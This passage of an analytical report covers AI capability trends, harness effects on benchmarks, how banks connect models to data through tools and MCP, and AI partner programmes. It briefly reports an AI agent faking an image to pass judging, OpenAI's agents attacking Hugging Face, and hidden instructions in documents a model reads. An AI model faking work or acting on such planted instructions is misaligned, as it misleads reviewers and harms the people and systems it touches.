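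METR's newer suite includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show that current models are weak at such work, but METR will have to test several generations of models on the same tasks to show whether they are improving.

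### Daily work inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with the length of task that agents complete at that rate for the two companies' own staff. For the same models, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

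OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check because it reports how often agents completed research tasks without help, with tasks grouped by the time a person would need. The last two rows of this table come from drawing METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the groups, and are not OpenAI's figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
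|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, and changing an October rate by one percentage point can raise an estimate from 16 minutes to 20. But they are close to Naam's figure of 12 minutes. The March curve also predicts 88% success on a seven-minute task, and Naam reported in September that OpenAI's agents had succeeded on 86% of tasks under 15 minutes in the first seven months of the year.

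If the rough curve is right, Naam is correct that the agents' reliable range is short and has grown slowly. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's trend. OpenAI's agents improved mostly on long tasks, which they went from probably failing to completing about half the time, and became only slightly more reliable on short ones. The improvement on long tasks helps a company that can easily check an agent's work and run it again, but a hospital that wants to order blood tests automatically needs better reliability on short tasks.

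The 33-fold gap probably overstates how much harder real work is, partly because the benchmark figure is extrapolated from index scores. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, which is 12 times the 15 minutes that Naam gave for OpenAI's research tasks in July, although Mythos is a different company's model. OpenAI also counts a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without human intervention, so one short correction can turn a nearly complete job into a failure. One in seven of the shortest tasks failed too, so something other than length must be stopping the agents, perhaps unclear instructions or missing access. If such failures account for most of the 20% that the standard allows, the 80% horizon will be very short however capable the model is.

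OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to hand over. The success rates understate the improvement if staff gave the agents harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if staff learned which jobs agents are good at. The type of work matters, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers also told OpenAI that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

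Cost also matters, because Ord's forecast of a slowdown allows scores to keep rising as long as each attempt gets more expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But researchers were also running more agents at once, so these figures don't show whether the cost of a completed task rose or fell.

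Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, is more cautious than METR's findings at Anthropic. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and found that people remain involved even where AI automates parts of the work. The companies may really differ, since Anthropic's fastest gains came from models it hasn't released. The methods also differed, as METR mainly tracked test scores while Google assessed the whole research process.

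### Full marks, unchanged impressions and deliberate pauses

People also describe AI as levelling off in three situations that have little to do with a limit on capability.

Scores on a test level off near 100% however fast the models improve, and test developers then need harder problems, which have become expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's suite would easily cost more than a million dollars. Two people would have to attempt each task to establish how long it takes, which comes to 3,200 hours of specialist work. Evaluators with small budgets will therefore tend to underestimate the newest models or give very wide ranges for them.

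Users may also notice no difference between one model and the next. A chatbot may already have been good at shortening emails two years ago, and a model that can prove theorems won't do it much better. Users' impressions are accurate about their own requests but are poor evidence about harder work. The public also can't judge models that developers keep for internal use. For a company whose tasks are all as easy as shortening an email, though, the practical effect is the same as a real plateau, because a better model won't help much and any remaining gains have to come from elsewhere.

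A developer can slow down on purpose. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

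If the companies carried out such a slowdown for a year or more, growth in the index and the time horizon would probably slow just as it would if the methods had stopped working. The difference would matter to a buyer, because developers that had only paused could start again within weeks and release what they had held back. So anyone who sees a flat stretch on these charts from late 2026 onwards should first find out how much the developers were training. OpenAI's pause was too short and too partial to show up in yearly trends.

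### Forecasts of a slowdown that are still open

The most prominent recent forecast comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an expert panel's assessment every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member 2026 panel. According to Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that building models with ever more compute and data produced the main advances of the past five years but is now reaching its limits, because new high-quality data is running short and compute for the largest models costs too much.

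The panel expects further advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Reasoning models already provided much of the progress after 2024, so the panel is partly describing a change that has happened. Its warning, like those of 2024, is about one method, and would be evidence for a plateau only if the overall trend also fell. The panel also wrote that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

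Naam disputes a different claim, that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. In September he calculated that AI's effect on AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added in an October essay that, per researcher, OpenAI had used 124 times as many tokens but run only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is good evidence that more AI activity doesn't translate directly into more research, although experiments also need computing time, which agents can't create. Naam still expects progress to be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of nearly any other technology, so executives who cite him in support of a plateau are misreading him.

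*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's first update of 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Faisal reports a doubling every 3.6 months for November 2026, which is almost exactly tenfold a year. The slowdown had therefore not arrived by then, but it could still come in 2027, when Ord also expects progress to slow appreciably.

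## How tools, company data and sector products extend a model

Training doesn't give a model a particular bank's loan files, however fast models improve, and a model can't open those files by itself. Other software has to fetch the records, run the calculations and store the result. This software works in much the same way in every industry, so an ordinary request at a bank is a fair example.

### A request for a credit memo

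Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow £12 million. An analyst at its bank asks an AI system to draft the credit memo, the document that recommends whether to lend and on what terms.

1. The *harness*, the software around the model, assembles the input. This consists of the analyst's request, the bank's instructions for writing memos and a description of each available tool. A description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs, such as a customer number and a range of years.
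2. The model produces a *tool call*, a structured request such as "get accounts, customer 40718, 2023 to 2025". It only writes the request and has no direct line to the bank's database.
3. The harness checks that the bank allows this tool and passes the request to a *connector*, software that links it to one outside system. The connector checks whether this analyst may see this customer's accounts, and returns either the records or a refusal.
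4. The harness adds the reply to the input and runs the model again. The model may now request the existing loan agreements or send figures to a calculator. This loop continues until the model produces a draft, or until it reaches the bank's limit on time or cost.
5. A credit officer checks the draft against the sources and approves, corrects or rejects it. The system logs the decision along with every tool call.

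The calculator does the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't correct wrong inputs. If the manufacturer has £4.2 million of cash a year to cover £3 million of loan payments, the ratio is 1.4, and a bank that requires 1.25 can lend. If the model uses the previous year's £3.6 million by mistake, the calculator correctly returns 1.2, and the memo recommends refusing the loan.

The connector should do the permission check in step 3, because it can refuse a request regardless of what the model produces. Instructing the model not to open other customers' files is less reliable, since a model sometimes fails to follow instructions and outsiders can hide instructions in documents it reads. The connector has to use the analyst's own access rights. If it logs in with one account that can see everything, every analyst can see everything too.

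Tool calls often fail. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine sets of tasks and examined the logs. On two sets of scientific programming tasks, nearly every run included at least one failed call. Agents that corrected an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, although this may partly reflect easier tasks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the sets, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. A better model can work around some of these obstacles, but somebody still has to repair the broken tools.

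### Retrieval

A large borrower's file can run to thousands of pages, too many to include in the model's input at every step. *Retrieval* means finding the few relevant passages and adding only those.

In a common version, software splits the documents into short passages in advance. A separate model converts each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a search arrives, the software converts it into a vector q and compares it with each passage's vector d:

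similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The system sends the highest-scoring passages to the model. Many systems add an ordinary keyword search, which is better at finding an exact name or clause number.

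A similarity score doesn't show whether a passage is still in force. A 2022 loan agreement and the 2025 amendment that replaced it may use nearly the same words and get nearly the same score, so a bank has to record which one is current. A stronger model may notice that a document seems to be missing and search again, but no search will find a waiver that the bank agreed to by telephone and nobody wrote down.

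### The Model Context Protocol

If every AI application needed its own connector for every outside system, a bank with 5 applications and 20 systems would need 100 connectors. With a common standard it needs only 25 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each system. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and OpenAI and other developers later adopted it. MCP divides the work between three roles:

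- The *host* is the application that the analyst uses. It runs the model and controls which tools the model may request.
- A *client* is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server. A host with four servers has four clients.
- A *server* is a program in front of an outside system, such as the accounts database. It offers tools, and can also offer documents to read and ready-made instructions.

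In the credit memo example, the client first requests the list of tools from the accounts server, and the host includes their descriptions in the model's input. When the model produces a tool call, the host passes it through the client to the server. The server runs the query and returns the result by the same route.

MCP standardises the format of these messages, so the bank can change its model without rewriting the connection to its accounts. It doesn't correct errors in the accounts. MCP lets a server require a login, but the bank has to define what each user may access.

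### What a sector product adds

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products for finance and health care, built around models that they also sell for general use. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 with connections to data suppliers such as FactSet, PitchBook and S&P Global, and to systems that store a company's own data, such as Snowflake. A bank generally still needs its own subscription to the supplier's data. That October, Anthropic added a version that works inside Excel and *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code for particular jobs, such as valuing a company from its expected cash flows. OpenAI followed in March 2026 with ChatGPT for Excel and its own links to financial data suppliers.

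The health care packages put more weight on legal and administrative requirements. Claude for Healthcare, launched in January 2026, connects to American databases of Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes and registered medical providers. It includes a sample skill for *prior authorisation*, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. OpenAI for Healthcare, launched the same month, includes a version of ChatGPT that cites medical literature and can draw on a hospital's policies. OpenAI offers hospitals audit logs, control over encryption keys and a *business associate agreement*, the contract that American law requires before a supplier handles a hospital's patient records.

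An *audit log* shows who made a request, which records the system opened and who approved the result. If a regulator later asks why the bank refused the manufacturer, the log of tool calls is better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards, which may not match what it did.

A hospital may not be allowed to use a model without these features, but a list of features isn't evidence that the work gets better. The most useful tests for improvement keep the model the same and change what surrounds it.

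### One model in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover the rules by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed the history when it grew too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

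Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when both are measured at maximum effort, where Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI sells the interface with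 these settings, so it has an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

Similar differences appear on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent gets the code from a published scientific paper and must reproduce the results. Kapoor and Narayanan's group at Princeton first tested models with CORE-Agent, a harness built for this benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding harness, instead. Correcting errors in the grading then raised the score to 95%.

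| Model and test | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| | Provider Adapter | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | General-purpose | 33.3% | $127 |
| | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |
| | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |

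The CORE-Bench figures in the table come from the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard and the results page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and predate the grading corrections. Each is from a single run, and the percentages imply a test of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which could be chance. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more in Claude Code, which is much less likely to be chance.

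The model also matters a great deal. In the Standard harness, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 7.8% to 62.7%. The widely quoted rise from 7.8% to 99.9% combines a better model with a better harness. These results don't establish fixed shares of the improvement for the model and the harness. Testing a model in a poor harness can also make it look less capable than it is.

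A developer can build a way to keep a model's reasoning between steps and supply it to every customer, so the results don't show that every bank needs a custom system. Kapoor and colleagues provide better evidence for specialisation. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat their general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs, though the general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24. But these tests used 2025 models, and Opus 4.5's success in Claude Code shows that a strong general harness can beat a specialised one.

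### Newer models on similar work

OpenAI's GDPval test compares models with professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to create 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A task took a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared unlabelled human and model results for 220 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the paper, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In later launch announcements, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

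The tools and reasoning effort may have changed between these tests, but the rise looks too large to come from better instructions alone. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully and inspect its own files, its win rate against the professionals rose by only five percentage points.

GDPval is less useful for judging whether integration limits value, because its tasks leave out most of the integration. Each task comes with its full context, and the test excludes proprietary software, personal information, extensive tacit knowledge and communication between people, all of which a credit memo needs. Models did worse on GDPval when the researchers supplied less context, which is some direct evidence that access to information limits what a capable model can do.

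The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test because it uses whole projects. It contains 240 pieces of past work, mostly from freelancers, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%.

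By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this gain came from changes to the test setup. The researchers had added more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until the first agent had improved it. They had also raised the spending limit per project from $30 in the original tests, as recorded in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

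Comparisons within one batch are fairer. In July, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, with the same kind of harness but three times the budget. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the leaderboard for 10 November:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
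| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | 17.1% |

The newer Fable version completed more than twice as many projects as the older one. If both had the same harness and budget, that is hard to reconcile with a plateau in capability. The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. This pace can't last, since one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and a second would take it past 100%.

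Two other findings from July apply to the credit memo. An automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. For example, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. A bank that replaces its credit officer with a second AI model could miss the same kind of fault. Success also didn't fall as projects got longer, contrary to what METR's time horizon and the step-accuracy formula predict. For varied work, a bank therefore can't assume that an agent will be safe on short jobs and weak on long ones.

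Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that progress on both tests should accompany real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean a profession can be fully automated. That seems right, because the Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking to the client, and a credit analyst who can't phone the manufacturer will often have an incomplete file.

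### Accuracy and reliability

A bank also needs to know whether an agent that drafts one memo correctly will do so again tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure this separately from accuracy. They use twelve metrics, grouped under four properties:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
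- *Robustness* is how much accuracy survives small changes, such as a reworded request or a failed tool. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 72/80, or 0.9.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it is right.
- *Safety* is how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much harm results.

For consistent results, they average this score over all tasks:

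(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs of one task that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each get 90% of memos right. One handles nine kinds of borrower correctly every time and always fails on the tenth kind, so it scores 1, and the bank can learn which borrowers to assign to its staff. The other has a 90% chance of success on every memo, so it scores 0.64, and the bank has to check all of its memos equally closely.

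The objection that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough is correct for this metric near the top of the accuracy scale. An agent with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1. On most business tasks, accuracy is still too low to guarantee reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but some remained sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

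The findings on confidence matter most for the bank's review process. Recent models' average confidence matches their average accuracy better than before. But an agent that reports 80% confidence in every memo, and gets 80% of them right, doesn't help the credit officer find the bad ones. Models got better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones in customer service, but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models got worse.

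Rule violations became much rarer, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. The researchers exclude safety from the overall average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare but severe harm. By their formula, an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 for safety.

The study used two benchmarks, each with one harness, and had another AI model judge the rule violations. The newest models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for Astra or the Fable models. Still, its results fit OpenAI's own records, in which agents became only slightly more reliable on short tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten can be useful while a credit officer reads every memo, but it would be a poor choice for sending out loan decisions by itself.

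### Whether custom integration lasts

The post about CORE-Bench gives two possible explanations for why Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered Opus 4.5, which would support the view that better models will make custom integration obsolete. Alternatively, Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code.

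The two explanations have different consequences for a bank. If detailed instructions hold back strong models, the bank should remove many of them whenever it changes model. If training the model and harness together produced the gain, the bank may have to use the developer's own harness to get the best results. That would give developers an advantage over independent software firms and make it harder to replace one supplier's model with another's. Nobody has yet run the tests that would distinguish between these explanations.

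The opposing argument is that stronger models gain more from good tools and data. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 14 percentage points, Sonnet 4.5's by 18 and Opus 4.5's by 36. Similarly, access to a bank's loan records helps a model that can draft a sound credit memo much more than one that can only summarise a document. But Claude Code is a general product, so the figures don't show that a bank's own custom work becomes more valuable as models improve.

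Both arguments seem right about different parts of the system. Step-by-step instructions, fixed sequences of tool calls and repairs for a particular model's habits are likely to lose value. A better model can also write connector code, which should make connections cheaper to build. Some other parts remain necessary however capable the model is:

- *Data access.* A model can't deduce whether the manufacturer missed a payment last month. It needs the record, and for a supplier's data it needs a licence as well.
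- *Permissions.* The bank has to decide who may see a customer's accounts or change a loan. A more capable agent can do more with excessive access, so these limits become more important.
- *Audit.* The log has to come from software outside the model's control. Otherwise, anyone investigating a mistake would depend on the account of the system that made it.

If an agent proved reliable over many memos, the bank might have its credit officer check only a sample of small loans and still review large ones in full. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial into regular use. A bank that does this will have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, because any of these changes can affect the scores.

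## How partner programmes work and who is paid

A bank that wants AI to draft its credit memos may lack the engineers to connect a model to its accounts and loan files. Model developers don't have enough engineers to do this for every customer, so they run ranked networks of firms whose staff they train and certify, form alliances with a few large consultancies, and set up separate deployment companies with outside investors. The customer usually pays the integrator for its work and the developer for use of the model. At Anthropic, however, the partners that receive the most money appear to be cloud companies, which earn it by reselling access to the models.

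### Ranked networks

Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026 and committed $100 million to it. Joining is free, and firms can rise through three tiers. Anthropic set out the minimum requirements in *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026):

| Tier | Active certified people | Joint customers in production over the past year | Public customer stories |
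|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

A certified person counts as active only if they have used Claude in the past 90 days, and Anthropic verifies each firm's standing every quarter.

The thresholds are the same for every firm, but they favour large firms because they are based on the number of certified people. Deloitte is making Claude available to 470,000 people and would need to certify about 0.2% of them for the top tier. A ten-person firm would need to certify everyone to reach the lowest tier and couldn't go higher without hiring. The top tier also requires only one customer for every ten certified people, compared with one for every five in the lowest tier. A bank can infer from a high tier that a firm has a large Claude practice, but not whether the practice is good.

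Anthropic pays separately for new business. A partner that brings in a customer earns referral credit. *Deal protection* usually means the first partner to register a sale doesn't lose it to another seller. Partners can track their commissions and contract values in an online portal, according to Channel Dive. CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* reports that "a significant portion" of the $100 million goes directly to partners, including for training and help with sales.

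The OpenAI Partner Network followed in June, with $150 million in funding and tiers called Select, Advanced and Elite. According to CRN's *OpenAI's New Partner Network*, the money is for training, service delivery, marketing funds and offsetting partners' costs. OpenAI ranks partners on sales performance as well as technical capability and deployment experience (OpenAI, 2026), so a high tier partly reflects sales.

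OpenAI also wants to train and certify 300,000 consultants by the end of 2026. If it spent the whole $150 million on them, that would be $500 each. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports that Anthropic has a second programme, the Claude Frontier Academy, with $100 million to train 10,000 forward-deployed engineers by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 each, which suggests much deeper training.

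More than 10,000 consultants had a Claude certificate by June, and Anthropic later reported more than 36,000 in *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*. Candidates sit supervised exams after an identity check, so a certificate is reasonable evidence that its holder knows the product, but not that a client's project worked. The size of the trained workforce also depends heavily on what counts as trained. EPAM, a software services firm, had more than 20,000 staff who had trained with Anthropic's academy but only about 1,600 with a certificate, according to CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*.

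Customer stories are closer to evidence of benefit, but partners choose which ones to publish. A firm with 15 happy customers and 85 disappointed ones could still meet the top tier's requirements. To find out whether partner-led projects succeed more often, someone would have to compare results across all customers.

### Alliances with consultancies

OpenAI's Frontier Alliances, announced in February 2026, are multi-year agreements with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. Frontier is OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), BCG and McKinsey help a client's leaders decide where to start and how to reorganise the work. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy, and then connect Frontier to the client's systems and data.

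Each consultancy sets up a dedicated team and has its staff certified. OpenAI provides technical help, information about its plans, and access to its product and research teams. It announced no fees to be paid by either side. OpenAI gains access to clients. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the company turned to consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the companies it needed to reach, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*.

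All four consultancies had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals, as Quinn notes in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*. This is useful for clients, since a consultancy that installs several developers' models can compare them. It also means that OpenAI is training consultants who may recommend a rival's model, such as Claude.

### Deployment companies

In May 2026 both developers set up companies to do the integration themselves. OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, including investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (OpenAI, 2026). At the same time, it agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 deployment staff. In July DeployCo also bought Northslope, an applied AI firm, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*.

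Anthropic announced its own venture in *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), a week before OpenAI announced its venture. The founding partners were Goldman Sachs and the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Anthropic's venture bought the startup Fractional AI, which then ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI. The venture took the name Ode in July.

| | DeployCo | Ode |
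|---|---|---|
| Funding | More than $4 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Control | OpenAI owns a majority | Standalone company |
| First engineers | Tomoro's, then Northslope's | Fractional AI's and some from Anthropic |
| Models it installs | OpenAI's | Claude first, rivals' models where needed |
| Early customers | Priority to long-standing OpenAI customers | Mid-sized firms, many of which its investors own |

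Blackstone helped conceive Ode after working with consultancies and small specialist firms and still seeing gaps in AI implementation across the companies it owns, according to Financial Express' *What is Ode with Anthropic?* (2026). Blackstone was buying integration services at the time, so its experience is better evidence of a shortage than a model supplier's opinion, but it now has money invested in Ode. The three lead partners each committed around $300 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

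DeployCo's investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, and their profits are capped, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). OpenAI's announcement left out the guarantee. In March, before the deal closed, The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI was offering the same return. Axios doesn't specify whether the return is yearly, but The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) describes it as annual, over five years. If so, and if it compounds, a $4 billion investment would have to grow to about $9 billion. A single payment of 17.5% would bring it to only $4.7 billion.

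With a guaranteed minimum and a cap, the investment resembles a loan. An investor mainly needs to believe that the guarantor can pay, and can worry less about whether deployment makes money. The $4 billion is therefore weaker evidence of demand for integration than it first appears.

### An engagement from diagnosis to production

Anthropic's example of a likely customer for its venture is a group of doctors' practices. Suppose such a group went through the stages that OpenAI describes for DeployCo:

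1. *Diagnosis.* Engineers talk to clinicians and IT staff to find out where time goes. They might find that staff spend most of it on requests to insurers for prior authorisation.
2. *Selection.* The group's leaders choose a small number of workflows to change. They should record how long each request takes now and how many the insurers reject, or nobody will be able to measure an improvement.
3. *Building.* The engineers connect the model to patient records and insurers' rules, and set limits on what it may open or send.
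4. *Testing.* Staff compare the system's drafts with old requests whose outcome they know. The engineers then correct the instructions, the data or the connections.
5. *Production.* Staff use the system for new requests and approve each one before it goes out.
6. *Maintenance.* Somebody repeats the tests when the model, the insurers' rules or the records system changes.

An OpenAI team usually has one to five forward-deployed engineers and stays with a client for months or years, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal. In one case from the report, the Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on an application for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed the bank another way to build it, which included agents that check other agents' work, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

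That would cut the errors by at least half, and it suggests that know-how was missing. But BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo, and the report doesn't explain how the bank measured accuracy or whether the model changed in the meantime.

Developers and investors haven't settled how to charge for this work. In November 2026 The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that Ode wanted payment by results. An integrator that charges by the hour earns more from a slow project. If it charged for results instead, it would lose money when the system didn't help, so its fees would be much better evidence of customer benefit than its certificates. The integrator and customer would first have to agree on a measure. The doctors' group, for example, could pay for each staff hour saved, but only if it had recorded the hours beforehand. Anthropic could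 still earn money from heavy use of Claude on a project that earned Ode nothing.

### The suppliers' case for deployment

In February, OpenAI claimed that what limits the value companies get from AI "isn't model intelligence". In June it wrote that the limiting factor was "no longer model capabilities". Both statements open announcements that promote integration partners, so they are sales material as well as diagnosis. Anthropic's partners have a similar commercial interest. When Anthropic (2026) and its investors announced an implementation firm, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said in the press release that the shortage of skilled implementation firms was one of the most significant bottlenecks.

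Both developers still act as if better models matter. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and an estimated $5.9 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The deployment companies also use future models as a selling point. OpenAI promises systems that will improve as new models arrive, and Anthropic and its partners wrote that Claude's capabilities change monthly or even weekly. Executives who cite these ventures as evidence of a plateau are therefore misreading them. The ventures do support the claim that integration limits value, but the companies behind them are planning for capability to keep rising.

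### Whether models will become commodities

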